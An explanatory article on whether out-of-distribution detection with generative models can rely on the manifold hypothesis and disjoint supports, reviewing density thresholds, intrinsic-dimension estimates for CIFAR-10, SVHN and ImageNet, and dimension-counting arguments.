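# The manifold hypothesis and disjoint supports as assumptions behind out-of-distribution detection with generative models

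## What are a support, a data manifold and out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input came from the distribution that produced a model's training data or from another. Generative models learn a whole distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind. They seem well suited to OOD detection because a model that has learned what ordinary data look like should be able to detect data that look different.

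Much of the research uses two public collections of small colour photographs: CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains digits photographed on buildings. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can only answer with one of its ten classes, so if it receives a house number from SVHN, it may call the digit a truck or a frog with great confidence. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a milder case, in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network confidently read it as a different one. An OOD detector should catch the house number before it reaches the classifier.

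### A test on one input

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats out-of-distribution detection as a hypothesis test. The in-distribution P is the distribution behind the training data, and the out-distribution Q is the unknown source of the inputs that a detector should flag. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from P, and the alternative is that x came from some Q in a family of distributions that excludes P. The detector computes a single-number score φ(x) and flags x when the score falls below a threshold k.

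Statisticians usually run such tests on a batch of data, which is easier because a thousand draws can reveal a small shift in the average that no single draw would show. But a detector that screens a classifier's inputs has to accept or reject each picture individually as it arrives.

Raising k catches more foreign inputs but also wrongly refuses more in-distribution ones. To avoid judging a detector by one arbitrary threshold, researchers plot the share of foreign inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs refused, for every k, and report the area under that curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that φ(x) > φ(y) when x comes from P and y from Q. If three CIFAR-10 pictures score 5, 7 and 9 and three house numbers score 4, 6 and 8, the CIFAR-10 picture scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance,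 and below 0.5 the detector tends to score foreign inputs higher than in-distribution ones. An AUROC applies only to the pair of distributions it was measured on, so a high value against house numbers does not show that the detector will catch X-rays.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, stress that OOD detection differs from outlier detection, though the two are easy to confuse. An outlier is an input that is unusual for P. A badly underexposed photo of a frog from CIFAR-10 may be an outlier even though it is in-distribution, and a draw from Q may be ordinary for P.

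### What a deep generative model provides

A deep generative model consists of one or more neural networks fitted to samples from a distribution P. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, distinguishes the ability to draw new samples from the ability to evaluate a density. It also distinguishes evaluating the density of the model's own samples from evaluating the density of an arbitrary input. OOD detection by density requires the density of arbitrary inputs, since the model did not generate the picture of the house number.

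Many of these models are trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters θ to raise the average of log p_θ(x) over the training data. In this literature, "likelihood" means the density or probability that a model assigns to an input. Zhang and colleagues note that in statistics the word strictly means a function of the parameters with the data held fixed.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that carries an image x to a vector z = f(x) of the same length, where z follows a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. Running f backwards turns noise into images. The density of an image comes exactly from the change-of-variables formula,

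log p_θ(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|,

in which J_f is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f expands volume around x.

In a diffusion model, noise is added to an image in small steps until only noise is left. A network learns the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images at each noise level, and the model uses this gradient to reverse the process. The same gradients define a deterministic path between noise and image. This is a continuous-time flow, so diffusion models also provide a density.

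In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a short code z, and a decoder turns codes back into images, with some random noise added. The model's density at an image x is an average over all codes, p_θ(x) = ∫ p(z) p_θ(x|z) dz. This integral is intractable, so training maximizes a lower bound on log p_θ(x) instead.

Autoregressive models predict each coordinate from the ones before it, so p_θ(x) is the product of the terms p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}). PixelCNN is the standard example for images. These models usually treat pixel values as discrete, in which case p_θ(x) is a probability rather than a density. Generation is slow because they produce values one at a time.

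Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks out of their experiments because these networks produce samples without a density that is easy to compute.

### Density and support

A density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. A uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 there, which is too large to be a probability. A density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth long gives a probability of only 0.001. The number a flow returns for a photograph is also a density, so it can be very large even when the region around the photograph has almost no probability.

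The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) formally defines it as the intersection of all closed sets of probability 1. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has support [0, 1]. The support of a Gaussian is the whole line, because its density is positive everywhere, however small it becomes far from the centre. Two Gaussians whose centres are a thousand standard deviations apart therefore have the same support, even though their samples are easy to tell apart.

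P and Q have disjoint supports when the supports have no point in common, like those of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Detection often needs only a weaker condition, mutual singularity, which means that some set has probability one under Q and probability zero under P. The uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] are mutually singular because their supports share only the point 1, which has probability zero under both. One support can even lie inside the other. For example, if P is uniform over a square and Q is uniform over a line segment inside it, a detector that flags exactly the points on the segment will flag every draw from Q and, with probability one, no draw from P.

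Perfect detection is impossible when P and Q have shared mass, or overlap. This means that both give positive probability to some region and have positive density on it with respect to a common measure, such as length, area or volume. For example, the uniform distributions on [0, 2] and [1, 3] overlap on [1, 2], so no detector can tell which of them produced the value 1.5.

### Manifolds and dimension

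A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension, D. The pictures may vary in far fewer than D independent ways.

A manifold is a smooth curved set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, illustrate it with the unit circle in the plane. The circle's ambient dimension is 2, the dimension of the plane. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it, and a short enough piece of it is nearly a straight line. The surface of a globe has intrinsic dimension 2 and ambient dimension 3.

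A dataset can have different dimensions in different places. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the dimension of the data manifold at a given point. For example, if the data lie on the surface of a globe and on a loop of thread beside it, the LID is 2 on the globe and 1 on the thread.

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below the ambient dimension D. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give an informal reason to believe this of images. Choosing every pixel at random practically always produces static, so natural images occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible images. A natural image also remains natural when it is bent or stretched a little, so that part of the space has some smoothness. The manifold's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways an image can change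 while remaining natural. For images of house numbers, these might include changes in the slant of the digit, the colour of the wall or the angle of the light.

In the literal version of the hypothesis, all the data lie exactly on a single manifold with the same dimension everywhere. Looser versions let most of the data lie only close to the manifold, let the dimension vary from place to place, or allow corners and crossings where the set is not smooth. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mostly use the literal version, which they consider useful even if it is slightly inaccurate.

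### Why a distribution on a curve has no ordinary density

A probability distribution spread evenly around the unit circle has no density p(x₁, x₂) on the plane. If it had one, the probability of any region would be the double integral of p over that region. But the circle is a curve with zero area, so the integral of any function over it is 0, while the probability of the circle must be 1.

The problem appears when we thicken the circle into a ring of width ε and spread the probability evenly over it. The ring has area 2πε, so the density inside it is 1/(2πε). The density is about 16 at a width of 0.01 and about 1,592 at a width of 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the ring thins towards the circle.

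The distribution does have a density along the curve. It is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, per unit of length, and integrating it over a quarter of the circle gives the correct probability of one quarter. Comparing this value with a density per unit of area is meaningless, because the two have different units.

The same argument holds for a d-dimensional manifold in D dimensions, which has zero D-dimensional volume when d < D. An ordinary flow or a VAE with Gaussian noise has a positive density per unit of D-dimensional volume everywhere. If CIFAR-10 images lie on such a manifold, these models can approach their distribution but never equal it.

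### Bishop's density threshold

The idea of detecting foreign inputs by their density goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Users of neural networks in industry needed some assurance that a network would stay reliable in routine service, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error. Bishop applied the idea to monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

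Out-of-distribution detection with a density model means fitting the model to the training data and flagging any input whose density p(x) is at or below a threshold λ. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) divides the input space into inliers, where p(x) > λ, and outliers, where p(x) ≤ λ. If λ is chosen so that the inliers hold 95% of the probability, the detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs as outliers.

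Infinitely many sets hold 95% of a distribution, so that percentage alone does not determine the rule. For a standard Gaussian, one could discard both tails, one tail, or a thin slice around the centre. Bishop's threshold discards both tails and keeps the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, the shortest set that holds 95%.

Whether this is the best choice depends on how foreign inputs are distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) catches the most draws from Q at a given rate of false alarms. Zhang and Wischik interpret Bishop's rule as the special case in which p_out is constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by p_in. Bishop's rule is therefore optimal when foreign inputs are spread evenly through the space. Images spread evenly through the space look like static, but foreign inputs such as images of house numbers do not.

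Scott and Blanchard, in *Novelty detection*, nevertheless describe flagging low density as the standard approach when only normal data are available for training. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) suggests that the approach's early success may have been a coincidence or due to the low-dimensional features that Bishop's model used. A later alternative flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. It accepts only inputs in the typical set, which are those whose log-density is close to the distribution's average. Together, these inputs hold nearly all of the distribution's probability.

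Disjoint supports would remove much of this worry. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the true density of P is zero at every out-of-distribution input and positive at every in-distribution one, thresholding that density gives an AUROC of 1, whatever shape Q has. For data on a manifold, the relevant density is the one along the manifold, set to zero everywhere else.

### The chain of assumptions

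To get from the manifold hypothesis to a working detector takes four claims:

- (a) the training data lie on or near a low-dimensional set;
- (b) the foreign data lie on or near another low-dimensional set;
- (c) the two sets do not meet;
- (d) the trained model has located the set that holds the training data, so that its score separates that set from the rest of the space.

Kamkari and colleagues describe the geometry using three manifolds, one for the training data, one for the out-of-distribution data and one around which the trained model concentrates its density. They assume that the two data manifolds do not intersect, arguing that detection would otherwise be ill-posed.

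The supports of P and Q can both be low-dimensional without being separated. They can be two circles in the plane that cross, or even the same circle, with P mostly near the top and Q mostly near the bottom. If the data lie only near a manifold, the supports can overlap even when the manifolds are far apart. For example, adding any amount of Gaussian noise to two well-separated circles makes the whole plane the support of both distributions. Separation also does not require low dimension, since two filled discs in the plane can lie side by side without touching.

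Claim (c) therefore needs a different argument. Zhang and colleagues argue from the content of the datasets that one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. This is plausible, but it implies only that house numbers have probability zero under that distribution, which is weaker than disjoint supports. Infinitely many samples from the square would never land on the segment inside it either, yet the segment is part of the square's support.

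Even if (c) is true, the model's density may be wrong. The model is trained on a finite number of images, none of them out-of-distribution, and maximum likelihood lowers the density elsewhere only because the total probability must be 1. This barely constrains the density in a very thin region, which can have high density and still contain hardly any probability. A model can therefore generate convincing animals and vehicles and still assign high density to pictures it would never generate. Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows, VAEs and PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. Zhang and colleagues, who believe that the two supports are disjoint, attribute this result to error in the fitted models.

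## Do natural data lie on low-dimensional manifolds?

Claims (a) and (b) hold that the training data and the foreign data each lie on or near a low-dimensional set. Whether this is true depends on how strictly one reads it. In more precise terms, the literal (or exact) version of the manifold hypothesis and its looser versions are as follows:

- The exact version puts all the probability on one smooth manifold M of dimension d < D, so that P(M) = 1.
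- The union version allows several separate manifolds, whose dimensions may differ.
- The singular version also allows corners, crossings and pinch points, where the set does not look like flat space however closely one zooms in.
- The nearness version requires only that the mean squared distance from a random input to some manifold M, ∫ d(x, M)² dP(x), is small.

The exact version is the easiest to refute, since a single region with a different dimension would disprove it. The version that only requires data to lie near a manifold is harder to refute and implies less, since even the noisy circles of the previous section satisfy it.

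### Intuition and theory

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues group the arguments for the hypothesis into intuition, theory and measurement. Besides the intuitive points about random pixels and deformed photographs, they note that image generators can produce convincing images from a short list of random numbers, and that compression can shrink an image file without a visible change. Both observations support the claim that images lie near a manifold better than the claim that they lie exactly on one, because a generated or compressed image only has to be close to a real one.

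The theoretical argument for the manifold hypothesis starts from the number of samples needed to estimate a density, which grows exponentially with D without further assumptions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, give the simple example of measuring a function only at the corners of a D-dimensional cube, which takes 2^D measurements. For CIFAR-10 images, where D = 3,072, that is about 10^925 measurements, and the dataset has only 60,000 images. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d instead. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite proofs that this remains true when the data only concentrate around the manifold. They take the success of generative models on datasets of ordinary size as implicit evidence for the hypothesis.

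It is certainly evidence that images have some structure, but other kinds of structure besides low dimension also make it possible to learn a distribution from relatively few samples. If all 3,072 coordinates were independent, the data would have full dimension, yet one could learn each coordinate's distribution separately from a few thousand samples.

Pope and colleagues tested how intrinsic dimension affects learning using pictures from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that turns 128 random inputs into an image. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, leaving 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the inputs free and fixing the rest at zero, then trained a classifier to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the classifier needed more examples to reach the same error. Changing the size of the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels a side, made almost no difference. So for pictures whose intrinsic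 dimension is low by construction, that dimension determines how many examples a classifier needs. Whether photographs also have low intrinsic dimension has to be measured.

### Estimating a dimension from nearest neighbours

If points fill a flat d-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r doubles the count on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel used this fact to derive the maximum-likelihood estimator of d that Pope and colleagues use.

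1. Pick a data point x and find its k nearest neighbours, at distances T₁(x) ≤ … ≤ T_k(x).
2. Assume that the data are flat and evenly dense within the distance T_k. A neighbour inside that radius then lies within distance t of x with probability (t/T_k)^d.
3. It follows that the logarithm of T_k divided by such a neighbour's distance has an average of 1/d.
4. Average the k − 1 observed logarithms and take the reciprocal, which gives the value of d that makes the observed distances most likely:

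m̂_k(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^{−1}.

5. To get one figure for the dataset, average 1/m̂_k(x) over all the points and take the reciprocal of that average.

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of x lie at distances 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. The four logarithms average 0.55, so the estimate is 1.8. If the distances are instead 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, the average is 0.049 and the estimate is 20. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

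Pope and colleagues applied the estimator to several public datasets, including MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Values per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

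All these estimates are at least 60 times smaller than the ambient dimension, and those for ImageNet are thousands of times smaller. The four datasets rank in the same order at every k, but the values are much less certain than the ranking.

### Sample size, noise and scale

Nobody knows the true dimension of a collection of photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on BigGAN pictures, whose dimension cannot exceed the number of free inputs. With 10,000 pictures of one breed and k = 10, the estimate was 11 for 8 free inputs, 27 for 32, and 32 for both 64 and 128. The pictures with 128 free inputs may have a true dimension below 128.

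Adding noise is a more informative check, because the noisy data must have at least as many dimensions as the noise. Pope and colleagues added random noise with a chosen number of independent dimensions to CIFAR-10. The highest estimate with 2,560 dimensions of noise was 197. With 256 dimensions, the estimate at k = 5 was 28, compared with 21 for the clean images. The estimator therefore missed nearly all of the added dimensions, and CIFAR-10 could have hundreds of dimensions of faint variation that it would also miss. But the estimate rose steadily with the noise, so the low estimate for clean images does show that a few kinds of variation account for most of the distance between them.

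Sample size explains much of the shortfall. If n points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest one to the centre lies at roughly n^(−1/d) of the radius. With 50,000 points, that is 0.4% of the radius in 2 dimensions, 58% in 20 and 90% in 100. In 100 dimensions, a local neighbourhood therefore spans almost the whole dataset, and it no longer makes sense to assume that the data within it are flat and evenly spread. For the nearest neighbour to lie at half the radius, the dataset would need about 2^100 points.

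The answer also depends on scale. A ring of radius 1 and width 0.01 is two-dimensional at distances well below 0.01 but looks one-dimensional at distances of 0.1. Camera noise changes each pixel separately, so it adds thousands of dimensions to photographs at very small distances, where storing pixels as 8-bit values also matters. The nearest neighbour of a CIFAR-10 picture is usually a different scene, at a distance much larger than the noise, so the estimates in the table describe a coarse scale. Using more neighbours makes the scale coarser still, and raising k from 3 to 20 doubled the estimate for CIFAR-10.

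Estimators also disagree with each other. Pope and colleagues ran three estimators besides maximum likelihood on CIFAR-10 and got dimensions of 7, 11 and 96. They preferred maximum likelihood because the other three were far off on BigGAN images generated with only 10 free inputs.

The errors may not cancel when estimates are compared, so data with a higher estimate may not have a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, which studies the vectors that neural networks compute at each layer. Almost every kind of layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a sheet into a line but cannot spread a line into a sheet, so the true dimension cannot increase across such a layer. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of both image classifiers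 and language models.

The formula accounts for the rise. In the early layers of three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to the nearest and the 64th-nearest neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved the ratios between the distances towards one and raised the estimate. The estimate closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance of the data spreads over different directions, which is a different property from dimension. They studied network layers rather than raw pixels, but researchers apply the same kind of estimator to images.

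### Separate manifolds for separate classes

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that a single dimension for a whole dataset is implausible. Describing a handwritten 8, for example, should take more factors than describing a 1. They propose that the support is a disjoint union of connected pieces,

supp(P) = cl(M₁) ⊔ … ⊔ cl(M_L),

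where M_ℓ is a manifold of dimension d_ℓ and cl adds its boundary points. If all the d_ℓ are equal, the union is itself a manifold, so only a difference in dimension conflicts with the exact version.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the support is disconnected by using a limitation of many generative models. A continuous network that transforms noise with a connected support can only produce data with a connected support. If the data lie in separate pieces, a single such model must therefore also generate points between them, while a separate model for each class need not. They trained a single model and a set of per-class models with the same total computation, then compared the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better.

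With Wasserstein autoencoders, splitting by class improved the FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random made it worse on both, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On SVHN, however, a random split scored better than a split by class, but with variational autoencoders the class split scored better. On CIFAR-100, the class split did much worse than a single model (209.9 against 145.0), which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images in each of the 100 classes.

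The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that the classes are at least nearly separate. They cannot show that the gaps between classes are empty, because separate models would have much the same advantage if a thin region of very low probability connected the classes. This matters for OOD detection because disjoint supports require empty gaps.

Brown and colleagues then applied the nearest-neighbour estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they tried except SVHN. To rule out sampling error, they repeated the estimates on random subsets of 1,000 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-100. The estimates differed much less between subsets of one class than between classes, again except in SVHN. This is good evidence that the classes differ geometrically. Given Schulte and Rügamer's result, it is weaker evidence that they differ in dimension,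 because classes of the same dimension could also give different estimates if their variance is spread differently across directions.

A single estimate for a mixed dataset can be much lower than the dimension of some of its parts. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all of BigGAN's inputs free to vary and another 64,000 with only one free. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined. The estimator's last step averages reciprocals, so the combined estimate is close to the harmonic mean of 22 and 3, which is 5.3. CIFAR-10, with an estimate of 26, could likewise contain classes of much higher dimension.

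Brown and colleagues do not claim that classes and pieces match exactly. For example, the 1s and 7s of MNIST may belong to the same piece. The dimension may also vary within a piece, which their hypothesis does not cover. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) also replaces the single manifold with several, and approximates the data with flat patches at a range of scales.

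### Points where no smooth manifold fits

The union version still requires each piece to look flat near every point. von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022), in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, study sets that don't meet this requirement. Their main example is a pinched torus, the surface of a doughnut with one ring of the tube squeezed to a single point. Near that point the surface looks like two cones touching at their tips, however far one zooms in. Sets of photographs could have similar points. Any picture becomes a uniform grey if its contrast is lowered far enough, so families of pictures that otherwise have nothing in common can meet at one image.

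To find such points in data, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck take the data points in a shell around a point x, between an inner and an outer radius. They use persistent homology to find the holes in the shape these points form, and compare them with the holes in a shell of points drawn from flat space of the same dimension. The average difference over many radii is the "Euclidicity" of x, and a high value means that the neighbourhood is far from flat. They report that the score detects singular structures and local geometric complexity in image data. With a finite sample, strong curvature can also raise the score, so a high value shows that a smooth manifold fits badly at the chosen distances, but doesn't prove that there is a singularity.

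A trained density model also provides evidence against a constant dimension. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) adapted the networks used in diffusion models to compute log-probability directly, and trained them on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They found that the dimension of the neighbourhood around an image, estimated from the model, varied substantially with the image's content. They present this as contrary to the usual assumption that the data are supported on a low-dimensional manifold. Two networks trained on sets with no images in common gave nearly identical log-probabilities, so memorised training images cannot explain the densities. The two networks could still share errors that come from their common design.

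The most explicit statistical test concerns language rather than images. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each as a vector called its embedding. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) count how many embeddings lie within distance r of a given token's embedding and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. If the embeddings lie on a manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, as long as r stays below a limit set by how sharply the manifold bends.

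Robinson and colleagues first test the null hypothesis that the neighbourhood of the token is a manifold with limited bending, and they reject it if the slope changes significantly. They also test a looser null hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. A narrow strip is a simple example, because it looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from farther away. On a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise, so they reject this hypothesis if the slope rises significantly. They test for a rise separately at small and large radii, and use a significance level of 0.001 for all tests.

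| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (small radius) | Fibre bundle rejected (large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are less impressive given the number of tests. If the 0.001 level applies to each token separately, we would expect about 50 rejections by chance in GPT2 and in Pythia6.9B, and about 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues describe the smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing, and those values are very low, at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for GPT2 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for Llemma7B. Even if we multiply it by the number of tokens, a strict correction, the smallest p-value in each of the four models is about 0.01 or less. So each model probably has at least one irregular token, which would be enough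 to refute the exact version, but most of the listed tokens could have been rejected by chance.

Robinson and colleagues chose the limit on r by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a manifold with high curvature could still fit if the true limit is smaller. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite vocabulary is a set of isolated points and so has dimension zero. The test therefore has to treat the tokens as a sample from a larger, hypothetical space. Embeddings are also parameters that a network learned, so irregularities in them are at most indirect evidence about photographs.

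### What a formal test can decide

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, showed how to test the nearness version with a guaranteed error rate. Such a test has to limit how complicated the manifold may be, because a curve with enough bends can pass through every point of any finite dataset. They limit its dimension d, its volume V and its reach τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, and a sharp bend or two strands that almost touch make the reach small.

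Given independent samples from a distribution inside a ball of radius 1, the algorithm reports one of two findings, which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ:

- there is a manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C whose mean squared distance from the data is at most Cε; or
- there is no manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ whose mean squared distance is at most ε/C.

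C is a constant that depends only on d. Because of the slack it introduces, both statements can be true at once, and then either answer counts as correct. The number of samples needed is of the order of

n = [ N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ) ] / ε², with N = V ( 1/τ^d + 1/(ε^{d/2} τ^{d/2}) ).

The formula does not include the ambient dimension D, so testing images with a million pixels takes no more samples than testing small ones, but d appears in the exponent. With d = 26 (the highest estimate for CIFAR-10 in the table), V = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10^41 samples before constants. The number of arithmetic operations is exponential in n. Robinson and colleagues add that the paper does not give the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice.

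Even a successful test would show only that the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, within some tolerance, because no finite sample can rule out a little noise around it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues still assume that the data lie exactly on the manifold, because this makes the mathematics tractable and its consequences match failures that researchers see in trained models, such as densities that become numerically unstable.

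## Does low dimension keep two distributions apart?

The crossing circles showed that low dimension alone does not guarantee claim (c), that the two sets do not meet. Many researchers still expect two thin sets in a space of thousands of dimensions not to meet. A standard argument from geometry supports this expectation if the positions of the two sets are unrelated. The same argument shows that perfect detection is often possible even when the sets meet.

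### Gaps, touching supports and shared mass

For bounded data such as pixel values, any two distributions P and Q stand in one of three relations:

- There is a gap between their supports.
- Their supports touch, cross or lie one inside the other, but P and Q share no mass.
- P and Q share mass.

Boundedness matters because unbounded disjoint supports can come arbitrarily close to each other, as the curve y = 1/x does to the horizontal axis. Bounded disjoint supports are at least some distance δ > 0 apart. A detector that assigns each input to the nearer support then stays correct as long as noise or compression moves the input by less than δ/2.

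Without a gap, detection can be perfect only if the detector has unlimited precision. In the earlier example, where P is on a square and Q is on a segment inside it, flagging exactly the points on the segment makes no errors, because the segment has no area. A detector with finite precision has to flag a strip around the segment. If the square has sides of length 1 and the segment runs horizontally from one side to the other, a strip of width 0.01 causes false alarms on 1% of the draws from P.

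The rule also requires knowing where the segment is. P has density 1 everywhere in the square, including the segment, so Bishop's density threshold gives every input the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. If there were a gap between the supports, the same threshold would separate the two distributions perfectly.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Le Lan and Dinh, for example, describe uniform distributions on the cubes [0, 10]³ and [10, 11]³ as having disjoint supports, although the cubes share a corner. *Time-reversed Flow Matching with Worst Transport in High-dimensional Latent Space* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, distinguishes disjoint, intersecting and overlapping supports, and reports that its method misses the overlapping kind unless someone defines the outliers explicitly. It illustrates intersecting supports with two Gaussians in the plane, but both have positive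 density everywhere, so they share mass.

### Counting dimensions

Near each of its points, a d₁-dimensional manifold in D dimensions is the solution set of D − d₁ equations. In ordinary space, one equation gives a surface and two give a curve. A point that lies on two manifolds must satisfy both sets of equations, which makes 2D − d₁ − d₂ in total. Each independent equation removes one dimension, so the intersection has dimension

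D − (2D − d₁ − d₂) = d₁ + d₂ − D.

If this number is negative, there are more equations than unknowns and the manifolds miss each other.

| Manifolds | d₁ | d₂ | D | d₁ + d₂ − D | Where they meet, if at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves in a plane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | at separate points |
| Two curves in space | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | nowhere |
| A curve and a surface in space | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | at separate points |
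| Two surfaces in space | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | along a curve |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 26 | 19 | 3,072 | −3,027 | nowhere |

The last row uses the highest nearest-neighbour estimates for the two datasets. Even if both were 60 times too low, their sum would still be below 3,072.

The count assumes that the manifolds are in general position, which means that their equations are independent. Two curves in space can cross, but almost any small shift of one removes the crossing. If we shift one manifold by a random vector η, the manifolds meet only if η equals the difference between a point on one and a point on the other. For two non-parallel line segments in space, these differences fill a flat parallelogram, and a random vector lands on it with probability zero. In general, the differences form a set of dimension at most d₁ + d₂, which has no D-dimensional volume when d₁ + d₂ < D.

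A random shift usually leaves a sizeable gap too. For small ε, the probability that the shifted manifolds come within ε of each other is roughly proportional to ε^(D − d₁ − d₂). For two segments in three-dimensional space, halving ε halves the probability, but for manifolds with the dimensions estimated for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it divides the probability by about 2^3,027.

When d₁ + d₂ is at least D, small shifts no longer reliably separate the manifolds. For example, two circles that cross in a plane still cross if one moves slightly. But if d₁ and d₂ are both below D, manifolds in general position have an intersection with fewer dimensions than either manifold. The intersection then has probability zero under both P and Q, as long as each distribution has a density along its manifold. In the circle example, a draw from either circle practically never lands on a crossing point. In general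 position, P and Q can share mass only if both have full dimension, like two partly overlapping discs in a plane.

If d₁ and d₂ differ, perfect separation does not require general position. A 19-dimensional manifold has no volume within a 26-dimensional one, wherever it lies, just as a segment has no area within a square. Position matters only when the dimensions are equal, because the manifolds could then coincide over a whole region.

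### Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) used this argument in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these networks, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the generated images lie in a union of manifolds with no more dimensions than the generator has inputs. The generator usually has far fewer inputs than an image has pixel values.

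Their main theorem concerns two distributions whose supports lie in closed manifolds. It has three further conditions:

- Both manifolds have dimension below D.
- The manifolds do not "perfectly align".
- Each distribution gives probability zero to any part of its manifold that has zero volume within the manifold.

Under these conditions, some discriminator separates samples from the two distributions with probability one. It is also constant around almost every point of either manifold, so it gives the generator no gradient to learn from.

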